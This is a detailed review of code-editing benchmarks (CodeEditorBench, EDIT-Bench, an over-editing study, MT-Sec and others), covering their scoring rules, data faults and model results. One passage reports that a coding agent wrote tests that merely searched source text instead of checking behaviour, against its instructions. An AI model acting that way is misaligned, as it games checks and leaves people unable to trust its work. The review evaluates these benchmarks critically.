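The leaderboard orders models by win rate, which combines the four tasks. If *n* models take part and a model's rank on a task is *r*, its score for that task is

$$1 - \frac{r-1}{n}$$

and its win rate is the average of the four scores. First place among 19 models is worth 1 and last place about 0.05. The name is a little confusing, since no two answers ever compete directly.

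Ranks discard the size of each lead, and the few-shot results show what that can do:

| | Debug | Translate | Requirement switch | Polish | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.5% (1st) | 51.7% (1st) | 30.3% (1st) | 1.13% (15th) | 0.816 |
| Gemini Ultra | 28.6% (2nd) | 44.3% (2nd) | 15.2% (8th) | 5.62% (3rd) | 0.855 |

GPT-4 led three of the four tasks and solved twice as many requirement switches as Gemini Ultra, but it has the lower win rate because it placed 15th in polish. The models just above it in polish scored only slightly higher, and the sixth-place score was 1.75%. If GPT-4 had scored 1.8% instead of 1.13%, it would have come sixth, and its win rate would have been 0.934. The difference in polish scores that decided the overall ranking may be mostly timing noise.

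Polish is also the main basis for a conclusion in the workshop version of the paper, where Guo and colleagues report that models designed to use feedback on code are significantly better at editing. One such model, OpenCodeInterpreter-33B, has the same base model as DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct. With zero-shot prompts on Plus, it scored lower than DeepSeek's version on debug (23.6% against 27.5%), translate (36.8% against 41.0%) and requirement switch (14.1% against 16.2%). Its higher win rate, 0.776 against 0.737, comes entirely from polish, so the scores for the separate tasks are more informative than the win rate.

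### What the models of 2024 could do

Guo and colleagues pooled the answers of all 19 models on Plus and sorted them by result. The models ranged from 7-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama to GPT-4, and all of them are long out of date. All figures are percentages of answers:

| Task | Passed | Wrong output | Crashed | Did not compile | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 21.57 | 53.41 | 13.40 | 7.51 | 4.11 |
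| Translate | 33.15 | 45.67 | 3.69 | 6.06 | 11.43 |
| Polish | 19.23 | 53.15 | 5.46 | 3.01 | 19.15 |
| Requirement switch | 11.18 | 64.74 | 10.94 | 8.09 | 5.05 |

Translation was the easiest task. The given program defines exactly what the new one must do. Many of the failures were programs that ran too slowly, and these made up 10.21% of all translate answers. Requirement switch was the hardest task, though its pass rate of 11.18% partly reflects prompts that do not fully specify the problem. Guo and colleagues interpret the low rate as a weakness in rewriting code to meet new requirements. To separate that weakness from the effect of incomplete prompts, a benchmark would have to give the same tasks with full descriptions.

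### Breaking code that already worked

The polish results come closest to a test of context preservation. The given program was already correct, so a model could pass every test by returning it unchanged, and a fair number of answers did. But only 37.47% of all answers passed every test. (The 19.23% in the table is lower because a pass there also requires the program to use less time or memory.) At face value, more than 60% of the models' attempts to improve a working program introduced a regression.

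Some of the failures may have other causes, such as time limits. For polish, the published limits equal the original program's average time and memory use, so a correct but slower answer could run out of time. But 18.24% of the answers passed every test without saving either time or memory, so the limits can't have stopped every slower program. The table most likely counts these answers under "other", where they would make up almost all of the 19.15%. In that case, timeouts and similar failures make up less than 1% of polish answers. Even if every answer under "other" had failed that way, at least 35% of all polish answers would still have returned a wrong output.

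Faulty code extraction is another possible cause. Models often surround their code with explanations, so a script has to extract the code before the tests can run. In the project's repository, Guo and colleagues call this step "quite challenging" and limit the script to the models they tested and others of the same series. Faulty extraction would usually leave code that doesn't compile, but only 3% of polish answers failed to compile. The software also works out which function to call, so if a model adds a helper function, the software might call the wrong one and record a wrong output even though the code compiles.

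A more serious reason for doubt is that some of the benchmark's data, available from m-a-p, the research community behind the project, has test inputs and outputs in different orders. One debug task, for example, asks for the length of the longest run of properly matched brackets. Its fourth input is `()()()()()`, for which the answer is 10, but the fourth output is 2, and the 10 is listed eighth. All ten outputs are correct values in the wrong order. Several other debug tasks have the same fault, including one that gives "true" as the answer to whether "a" and "b" are anagrams.

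If the judging software had read the tests in that order, it would have rejected almost every correct program for those tasks. Scores near 50% on Primary suggest that the software mostly used correctly matched tests. The fault could still have lowered some scores, and anyone who reuses the published files needs to fix it first.

Other tests are too lenient. Some Java functions rearrange a list in place and return nothing, so their expected output is "null" for every input. The judging software prints only what a function returns, so a program that leaves the list in the wrong order passes as long as it doesn't crash.

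The polish result is therefore reasonable evidence that models of that generation often broke working code when asked to speed it up, but it is a poor estimate of the rate. The figure also pools all 19 models, and the weaker ones may have produced much of the broken code.

### Adapting code without keeping anything

None of the four tasks asks for a new feature and also tests whether the existing behaviour survives. The shop function required both, because the model had to add a discount while an empty order still cost 0. Polish adds no requirement, though it does test whether old behaviour survives. Requirement switch adds a requirement but never tests the old behaviour, so a model can delete the original function and still get full marks. Its score measures how well a model adapts code and is almost no evidence of whether the model can preserve existing behaviour.

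Each task in CodeEditorBench has only one turn, so the model never has to build on its own earlier decisions. The contest programs are also short, with few distant parts that an edit could break. The benchmark doesn't measure how much of the code a model changes, so a complete rewrite and a one-line fix get the same score on debug, translate and requirement switch.

The fixed instructions are another limitation. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) started from a catalogue of 180 code benchmarks and looked for ones that test editing on request. CodeEditorBench was one of three that met the other criteria, but the paper excluded it because its instructions were not written by people. One of the two it kept, CanItEdit, has 105 hand-written Python problems, each with a detailed instruction and a short, "lazy" one. Its makers checked that every set of tests fails on the old code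 and passes on the correct edit. Recent papers on editing, such as *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) and *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026), often use CanItEdit together with a benchmark from the makers of the coding agent Aider.

### Little use on newer models

Guo and colleagues planned to keep adding models, but their leaderboard lists only the original 19. At least one developer of open models has run the benchmark itself. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a win rate similar to the 86.2% of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which is about seven times its size. These win rates can't be compared with those on the original leaderboard, where GPT-4 scored 85.5% zero-shot, because a win rate depends on which other models take part.

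The leading models of 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published scores on CodeEditorBench. They would very likely repair inserted bugs and translate short programs much better than GPT-4 did. Requirement switch would probably still limit their scores, because one example often fits several rules. A model could get around this by recognising the LeetCode problem from its example, but then a high score would partly measure memory.

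## EDIT-Bench and the over-editing study: changing only what was asked

CodeEditorBench gives every model the same fixed instructions and mostly does not score a complete rewrite lower than a one-line fix. Two later projects each address one of these weaknesses. EDIT-Bench, from November 2025, uses requests that developers typed while working on their own code. The over-editing study by Zhu and colleagues, from September 2026, measures how much code a model changes beyond what a repair needs.

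### Requests from developers at work

*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from a free extension for the code editor VS Code. A developer highlights some code, types an instruction, gets an edit from each of two models, and accepts one or neither. The extension gathered 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users.

The instructions are vaguer and more informal than those benchmark makers usually write. One reads "do not use R style, use python style", and others are just pasted error messages. The highlighted code has a median length of 138 tokens, in files of about 4,500 tokens.

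Chi and colleagues kept the roughly 1,700 requests about Python and JavaScript, then dropped near-duplicates and trivial edits such as adding a comment. About 470 remained, but they could write working tests for only 109, so the set probably leans towards edits whose results are easy to check. GPT-4o then translated each problem into the other human languages in the set, which gave 540 problems, or 545 according to the published abstract of *EDIT-Bench*. The translated copies contain the same programs, so the scores depend on just over 100 distinct edits.

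### Writing tests for vague requests

Five experienced programmers wrote the tests by hand. They had the instruction, the file, the highlighted code and the user's cursor position, along with sample solutions from two models. The tests had to match what the user wanted and accept different ways of doing it. The programmers dropped any request that was still ambiguous with this information. A second programmer reviewed each set of tests.

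One instruction that Chi and colleagues kept is the single word "remove". It could mean deleting a class or a function, but the user had highlighted nothing to delete, and the file contained faulty versions of two functions, `remove_vertex` and `remove_edge`. They conclude that the user wanted working versions of both. This is plausible, but a model that guessed differently would fail for misinterpreting the instruction rather than for writing bad code.

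The researchers first tried using a coding agent to write the tests. It often wrote tests that searched the source code for particular text instead of checking what the program did, even though they had told it not to. Every model scored 0% on the tests from the fully automated process.

### What 40 models scored

In the main experiment, the model receives the instruction, the whole file and the highlighted code. The prompt tells it to change only the highlighted section and return the entire file. The score is pass@1.

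Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 64.8% and was the only model above 60%. The best open model, GLM-4.6, scored 56.5%. Models did better at fixing bugs (52.2% on average) than at optimising code (44.6%) or adding features (39.6%). The problems that at most half the models solved had instructions just over a fifth as long as the rest, so working out what the user meant was probably a large part of the difficulty. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would likely score higher.

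Chi and colleagues also varied how much seven of the models knew about the user's screen. All figures are percentages of problems solved:

| | File only | With highlighted code | With highlighted code and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini | 60.0 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.5 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 44.8 |
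| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 | 53.0 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
| Average | 55.8 | 56.5 | 55.1 |

Highlighted code in the prompt helped five of the seven models, and the average gain was 0.7 points. Chi and colleagues call it crucial to performance, which is too strong a claim for such a small gain on so few distinct problems. The prompt with the highlight also tells the model to leave the rest of the file unchanged, and the file-only prompt does not, so the gain could come from either the highlight or the instruction.

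Adding the cursor position to the highlight helped two models, hurt four and made no difference to one. The average fell only because GLM-4.6's score dropped by 11.7 points, while the other six models gained 0.3 points on average. The cursor may add little once the model knows which lines the user selected.

### What the tests leave unchecked

The prompt forbids changes outside the highlighted code, but many of the tests don't check for them. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur audited the benchmark and found a median of four tests per problem, with 56% of the tests covering only the edited code. In one task, the model must add dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could alter the network's existing layers and still pass.

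Other tests do catch such damage. When a user asked for a new `save_table` method, five of the twelve leading models also needlessly deleted the existing `print_table` method. The tests rejected this regression.

Some tests reject correct answers. Every model failed the same 15 of the 108 problems in the audit, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur traced 11 of these to faults in the benchmark. One test requires 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, when the sum is 7. These faults limit the highest realistic score to about 90%. EDIT-Bench is reasonable evidence of how well a model interprets real, informal requests, but weak evidence of whether it leaves the rest of the file alone.

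### CanItEdit's excess-code measure

An earlier benchmark also tried to measure unnecessary edits. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the CanItEdit problems and a score called ExcessCode, the share of changed lines that the tests never execute. ExcessCode counts only answers that pass the tests. If a passing answer changes 20 lines and the tests run 19 of them, its ExcessCode is 5%.

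With detailed instructions, GPT-4 solved 63.3% of the problems and had an ExcessCode score of 0.15. Cassano and colleagues call this score a fraction, but some models scored above 1, so the figures must be percentages. Nearly all the models scored below 1% with detailed instructions.

Such low figures are weak evidence that a model avoids unnecessary edits, because ExcessCode doesn't count unnecessary code that the tests execute. If a model rewrites a working loop and the tests run the new version, its ExcessCode score is zero. A better measure has to compare the model's edit with the smallest one that would have worked.

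### Bugs with a known smallest fix

To get this comparison, Zhu and colleagues broke working programs. They took 400 functions from BigCodeBench, the collection behind ConvCodeWorld, and used a script to make one or two small changes to each. The script might replace `<` with `<=`, shift a loop's limit by one, or reverse a sort order. They kept a function only if it then failed its tests.

Undoing the change gives a small reference repair. Half of these repairs change a single Python token, such as a name, number or operator, and none affects more than two lines. The functions average about ten lines of executable code.

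The measure of edit size is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Zhu and colleagues count it in tokens, ignoring comments and formatting, and divide by the length of the longer program. Let *d* be this normalised distance, *C* the broken function, *G* the reference repair and *M* the model's repair. The excess is

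$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

An excess of zero means the model's edit was as large as the reference repair, and a positive value means it was larger.

Both distances are measured from the broken code. Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026) write in *Consistent or Sensitive?* that older evaluations of code revision often measured how close the model's answer came to an expected revision. That method can penalise a small, correct fix for differing from the expected one.

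Suppose the shop's discount should apply to orders of 100 or more, but an inserted bug has changed `>=` to `>`:

```python
def order_total(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

The body has 18 tokens, and the reference repair replaces one of them, so its distance is 1/18, or 0.056. Now suppose a model corrects the comparison but also adds two lines at the top:

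```python
    if not prices:
        return 0
```

The model replaced one token and inserted six, and its version has 24 tokens. Its distance is 7/24, or 0.292, so the excess is 0.292 − 0.056 = 0.236. The new lines don't change the result, because the sum of an empty list is already 0. Both repairs pass the same tests.

Edit size can't replace the tests, because a model that returns the broken function unchanged makes the smallest possible edit without fixing anything. Zhu and colleagues therefore report the pass rate separately and average the excess only over repairs that pass. They also report added cognitive complexity, a count of extra branches and nesting, because even a short edit can make code harder to follow.

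### How much the models over-edited

The study covers 50 settings, many of them paired runs of the same model with and without extended reasoning. The average excess was 0.195. For a function of the median length (102 tokens), this is equivalent to inserting about 27 tokens, while the reference repair typically changes one or two.

These are the results for some of the models without extended reasoning. The last two columns come from a second prompt that also asked the model to preserve the original code:

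| | Passed | Excess | Passed, asked to preserve | Excess, asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 | 88.5% | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| Mistral Medium | 80.2% | 0.132 | 80.2% | 0.119 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium passed almost equally often, but GPT-5.5's excess was more than twice as large, a difference that pass rates alone would not show. But across the whole study, the models that passed most often also tended to edit least.

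Neither reasoning nor a larger model size reliably reduced over-editing. Reasoning made some models' edits smaller and others' larger. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. It found that 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63.2% were new solutions rather than patches to the existing code. It also found that 34.7% changed the function's outputs or side effects. In one case, GPT-5.5 repaired a program that recorded processor use with one entry per line. The repaired version passed all the tests but wrote a single JSON array instead, which would break any other program that read the file line by line.

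### Asking for smaller edits

The ordinary prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". With that clause, the excess fell in all 50 settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131. Added complexity fell by 26.6%, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points.

Models can therefore make smaller repairs than they do by default without losing correctness. The default figures may be somewhat inflated, since the word "complete" in the prompt could lead a model to add things. But both prompts contain that word, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

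Instructing models to make minimal edits reduces over-editing but doesn't eliminate it. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also inserts bugs into working programs, and its main prompt includes an instruction to edit as little as possible. Its precision score is the share of a model's changed lines that the fix needed, with an allowance for fixes slightly larger than the reference. On single-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76.1% of the time, but its precision was 39.7%. Without that instruction, its precision was below 20%.

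On a second set, which includes longer bugs and code from real projects, GPT-5.5 passed more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% against 75.8%) but had lower precision (60.9% against 77.8%). The link between passing and editing less in Zhu and colleagues' study is therefore not a general rule.

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, models that could retry up to three times fixed more bugs, but the precision of their edits mostly stayed the same or fell, even when they received test results. The coding agent Claude Code reached only about 50% precision. A repair loop like ConvCodeWorld's would count the extra fixes without recording how much other code the model had changed.

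Some of that extra editing breaks the code. In a sample of the benchmark's failed answers that contained some correct edits, the model had fixed every inserted bug but introduced a new error in 39.2% of cases.

### Training a model to edit less

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make smaller repairs. Their simplest method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce reference repairs. After this training, the model fixed 93.2% of bugs of the types it had trained on but only 45.8% of bugs of new types. It also got worse at ordinary programming: its score on another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

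Reinforcement learning worked better. The model wrote 16 repairs for each broken program, and software gave every repair a reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E & \text{if the repair passes} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

After this training, the model fixed 78.2% of bugs of new types with an average excess of 0.050, and its LiveCodeBench score stayed at 33.2%. When the reward depended only on passing tests, the excess was 0.189, so that reward was evidently not enough to teach the model to avoid unnecessary changes.

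A working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores worse under the formula than a broken one. That makes sense as a way to push a model towards small edits, but few developers would prefer the broken repair.

Training also reduced the model's excess editing on real Java bugs, from 0.114 to 0.060. However, it fixed only 7.0% of those bugs, about the same as before training, so this part of the evidence is weak.

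### Do people agree with the measure?

Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. They judged which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. When a majority had a preference, they preferred the repair with the lower excess 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. Added complexity predicted their preference less accurately, at 72.7% for ease of review and 69.2% for faithfulness.

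The developers were few and knew the researchers, but the agreement on excess distance is too strong to dismiss for those reasons. A more important limitation is that the developers weren't asked which version was the better code.

### When a larger edit is better

A small repair isn't always the best one. A developer may be glad if a repair also adds a missing input check, and a one-line patch may leave in place the poor design that caused the bug. The bugs in this study were simple, but some large edits were still reasonable. One annotator examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and judged 79 to contain unnecessary changes, 17 to be valid alternative fixes and 4 to be unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 17.7% of the repairs that the measure penalised most were legitimate.

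Inserting bugs also favours small edits by design, because the code was correct before the script changed it and restoring one or two tokens is always enough to fix it. Zhu and colleagues therefore exclude new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where a large edit may be what the user asked for.

There is still a strong case for a small edit when the request is to fix one bug, because a small edit is easier to review and the model can suggest further improvements without making them. Excess distance is a good measure for this kind of request, but it would be misleading as a general score for code quality.

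### Whole files, diffs and the Aider benchmark

The format of the answer also affects what a model can change by accident. EDIT-Bench requires the whole file back, so a model has to copy thousands of tokens correctly to change a small section. A diff contains only the lines to change and their replacements, and the software that applies it leaves the rest of the file alone. But a diff can fail if the model gets its format wrong, and a model can make unnecessary changes in a diff as easily as in a whole file. MT-Sec, a multi-turn security benchmark, also tests models on diffs.

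The best-known benchmark that records the format comes from Aider, an open-source coding agent. Aider's *Code editing leaderboard* describes the first version, which had 133 Python exercises from the teaching site Exercism. The model had to edit the files so that its changes applied without human help. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both reached 84.2%, and Aider replaced the benchmark with a harder one, polyglot.

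Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails its first attempt sees the test results and gets a second attempt. The main score is the share of exercises solved by the second attempt. In a January 2025 run, Aider paired DeepSeek's R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the edits. The pair solved 27.1% of the exercises on the first attempt and 64.0% by the second, so much of the final score came from fixing failed first attempts.

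Polyglot separately reports how often a model follows the required edit format. When editing with diffs, o1 solved 61.7% of the exercises and used the correct format in 91.5%. Some of its failures may therefore have come from formatting errors rather than programming errors. The benchmark doesn't measure unnecessary edits.

Polyglot scores are a poor substitute for EDIT-Bench scores. Chi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between the two across 17 models. With so few models, the true correlation could be much stronger or zero.

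Published Polyglot scores have hardly changed since 2025. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot* still listed GPT-5 first with 88.0%, a result from August 2025. The newest score in AI Stats' *Aider Polyglot* is 80%, for Seed 2.0 Pro in February 2026. The leading developers appear to have stopped reporting Polyglot results for their newest models, which would probably score close to the maximum.

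## MT-Sec and SpecPath: the same requirements told in different ways

EDIT-Bench and the over-editing study give the model one request per task. Several other experiments spread the requirements over a conversation and measure how much this lowers performance. They keep the final requirements fixed and change only how the user presents them. If a model can write a correct program from one complete prompt but fails when the same information arrives in pieces, the task itself was within its ability.

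### Cutting one prompt into pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which ICLR (2026) chose as one of its outstanding papers, splits prompts from one-shot benchmarks into "shards". The first shard gives the general aim, and each later shard adds one detail. For the shop function, the first shard would ask for a function that adds up the prices in an order. The rules on empty orders, negative prices and discounts would follow in separate messages.

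The study covers six types of task. One consists of 100 Python problems, 45 from HumanEval and the rest from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithm exercises. GPT-4o proposed the shards, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. They dropped any problem whose score fell by more than a fifth when a model got all the shards in a single prompt.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the full set of shards, reveals at most one per turn, and rephrases it to suit the conversation. The model under test is not told that more details will follow. It may ask a question or write a program, and software tests every program. The conversation ends when a program passes or the shards run out, so the model can make several attempts, but it gets only one when given the full prompt.

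A third setting puts all the shards into one prompt as a bulleted list. Comparing it with the original prompt shows how much of any loss comes from the rewording alone.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Each model worked on each problem ten times in each setting, with randomness on. A code answer scores 100 if it passes all tests and 0 if it doesn't. From the ten scores *S* for one problem, Laban and colleagues calculate two measures besides the average:

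$$\text{Aptitude} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad \text{Unreliability} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude estimates how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Both are then averages over all problems. An example from the paper, with ten problems, shows why the distinction matters:

| | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
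|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt: solves nine problems every time, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces, case 1: solves six problems every time, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces, case 2: solves nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The average falls from 90 to 60 in both cases. In case 1 the model can no longer solve three problems, while in case 2 it can still solve all nine, but only some of the time. Across the six tasks and 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability more than doubled. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less dependable and lost relatively little ability.

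These measures are crude for tasks with only two possible scores, such as code. Any problem that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. A drop from ten successes to eight therefore raises unreliability by the largest possible amount, while a drop from eight to two changes neither measure. The average pass rate is more informative for code.

### The loss on code

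All 15 models passed fewer code problems when the details came one at a time. These are average pass rates in percent for some of them:

| | Full prompt | All pieces in one prompt | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
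| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Average of all 15 | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

The average loss on code is about 21 points, or 30% of the original score, which is smaller than the 39% average over all six tasks.

Nearly a third of the loss on code comes from the rewording, not the conversation, because it appears even when the model gets all the pieces in one bulleted prompt. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rewording explains almost the whole loss. Laban and colleagues play down the rewording because the bulleted prompts kept 95.1% of the original performance across all tasks, but on code they kept only 91%. The evidence that conversation itself lowers performance is much stronger for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost under 2 points from the rewording and another 27.6 from the separate turns.

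These models are now old, but *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the comparison with five models and still found the effect. Averaged over several tasks, all five scored lower when the instructions came in pieces, by 13.7 to 22.4 points. On code, the loss varied a lot from model to model.

### Why earlier answers do damage

A follow-up experiment by Laban and colleagues helps explain the loss. After the last shard, the user sent one more message that repeated every requirement and so contained the same information as the bulleted prompt. GPT-4o averaged 76.6% over four tasks, including code, compared with 59.1% without the repetition and 90.9% with the bulleted prompt alone. The remaining 14-point gap from the bulleted prompt must come from the conversation before the final message, most plausibly from the model's own earlier answers. Restating all the known requirements at every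 turn helped less, with a score of 65.3%.

Other results fit this explanation. On the code and math tasks, the average score was 30.9% when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4% when it first did so in the last fifth. This is weaker evidence, because a model may answer early on some kinds of problem and wait on others. Even correct programs were longer after a conversation, averaging 850 characters against 668 for the full prompt. Laban and colleagues think the models keep parts of their early guesses after the user has supplied the real requirement.

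Turning off randomness cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the model received the full prompt, but unreliability stayed near 30 when it received one piece per turn. On 31 problems cut into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already much less reliable with two pieces.

Laban and colleagues expect the loss to be larger in real use because their simulated conversations always end with complete information. This isn't certain, because the simulated user only supplies missing details, whereas the developers in SWE-chat corrected the agent or rejected its work after almost half of their prompts, which gives a model more chances to recover. The shards also only add information, so a model never has to drop a requirement that the user has withdrawn.

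### How MT-Sec turns one task into three turns

In MT-Sec, users change their minds about earlier requests as well as adding new ones. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, starting from 792 one-shot tasks in two existing security benchmarks, SecCodePLT and BaxBench. Each task has ordinary tests, plus security tests that check whether the running program has a particular kind of weakness, such as letting an attacker run commands on the server.

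GPT-4o rewrote every task as three conversations of three turns each, for a total of 2,376. One task asks for a function that runs any system command the user chooses, with arguments. In the expansion version, the first turn asks for a function that runs commands without arguments, the second allows one argument, and the third allows any number. In the editing version, the first two turns ask for a fixed command, and in the third the user says they have changed their mind and want to choose the command. In the refactoring version, the first turn describes the required function, and a later turn asks the model to break the code into smaller functions.

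All three conversations end with the same requirements as the original task, so the original tests still apply. Software checked that the conversations kept details such as function names and return values. Three security experts then reviewed the conversations, and for 93.1% of them, at least two experts agreed that the conversation contained everything needed to pass the tests. Rawal and colleagues rewrote faulty conversations by hand.

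The main score is the share of tasks whose final program passes both the ordinary tests and the security tests. The benchmark runs no tests after either of the first two turns.

### A fall of about a quarter

Each cell gives the percentage of programs that were both correct and secure:

| | One prompt | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 47.7 | 40.0 |
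| GPT-5 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.1 | 30.9 | 36.4 | 42.0 | 36.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 44.7 | 30.2 | 39.0 | 44.7 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8 | 26.1 | 37.0 | 40.3 | 34.5 |

Rawal and colleagues summarise the results as a consistent fall of 20 to 27%. For most of the leading models this matches the relative fall from the first column to the last. Claude Opus 4, for example, lost 11.9 points, or 23% of its original score. DeepSeek-V3 falls outside the range, with a loss of only 13%.

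The type of conversation matters more than the summary suggests. Claude Opus 4 lost 21 points in expansion but 4 in refactoring, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost none. A refactoring conversation starts with the main requirements, so the model can write a complete solution at once and then has to keep it working. In expansion and editing, the first program solves a smaller or different problem.

Expansion also has its own scoring rule, which may affect the size of the fall. Before testing, the software joins the code from all three turns, because the model may have spread its solution over several answers. A final answer that leaves out an earlier function can therefore still pass, but outdated code can also remain in the program.

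Most of the drop is in correctness, but security also contributes. 64.6% of Claude Opus 4's programs passed the ordinary tests with one prompt, compared with 45.5% in expansion. Among the programs that passed, the insecure share rose from about 20% to 32%.

In one published example, Qwen3-8B met a security requirement when given the task in one prompt but failed to meet it when the task was spread over several turns. The task was to sign a message with a chosen hashing algorithm (a method for computing a short code from data) and raise an error if the algorithm was insecure. In the editing version, the first two turns used a fixed, secure algorithm, and the third asked for a choice of algorithms and restated the rule about insecure ones. The model then wrote a list of permitted algorithms that included insecure ones. Rawal and colleagues suggest that the change to a more flexible design may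 have distracted the model from the restriction.

### Is the conversation simply too long?

A three-turn conversation contains more text than one prompt, and long inputs can lower a model's performance. To test whether length explained the lower multi-turn scores, Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two turns with unrelated programming tasks and gave the whole original task in the third. These conversations were about twice as long as the expansion ones, with 566 tokens against 277. On the SecCodePLT tasks, o4-mini scored 58% in this setting, slightly above its one-prompt score of 56.8%. It scored 38.7% in expansion, where the earlier turns were related to the task, so length does not explain that drop.

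A second check put all three expansion requests into a single prompt, in order, so the model had the same instructions but no earlier code of its own:

| | Original prompt | Three requests in one prompt | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 56.8 | 51.8 | 38.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 53.5 | 49.8 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5 | 49.6 | 36.4 |

The longer instructions account for between 18% and 28% of the loss. The rest appears only when the model answers each request before the next one arrives. This is good evidence that length is not the main cause, and it agrees with Laban and colleagues' experiment in which the user repeated everything at the end.

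Length could still matter in longer conversations, because a few hundred tokens is very little for these models. Conversations in *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building web pages through dialogue, can exceed 100,000 tokens. One of Claude Sonnet 4's scores there rose from 42.0 to 47.8 when its token limit was cut from 30,000 to 10,000. The single-turn score was 76.1, so even in these long conversations, length accounted for only part of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance.

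More turns seemed to lower scores in MT-Sec. In a small trial with 50 tasks, o4-mini's score fell from 54% with one prompt to 48% with three turns and 38% with ten. Each task accounts for 2 percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Diffs

Rawal and colleagues also had six models write a full program at the first turn and only diffs at the second and third. On the SecCodePLT editing conversations, using diffs lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure for all six models. That share fell from 46.9% to 44.6% for o3 and from 42.9% to 22.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The share of programs that were correct but insecure rose by 0.6 to 4.7 points.

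The scores do not separate diffs with a faulty format from diffs that made the wrong change. Results with Aider suggest that format can be a large part of the problem. In expansion conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31.7% when it rewrote the whole file but 7.0% with Aider's search-and-replace diffs, because it often ran out of attempts before producing a diff that Aider could apply. o3 scored almost the same with both formats, 37.8% with diffs and 38.7% with whole files. The overall finding is therefore better evidence about how well particular models wrote diffs in 2025 than about diffs in general.

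### Agents lost more than models alone

The agents started from a slightly better position in two out of three cases and lost more in every case. All the figures are for GPT-5:

| | One prompt | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 51.4 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| Aider | 53.0 | 25.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| Codex | 50.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 43.9 |
| OpenHands | 52.5 | 27.2 | 35.1 | 40.3 |

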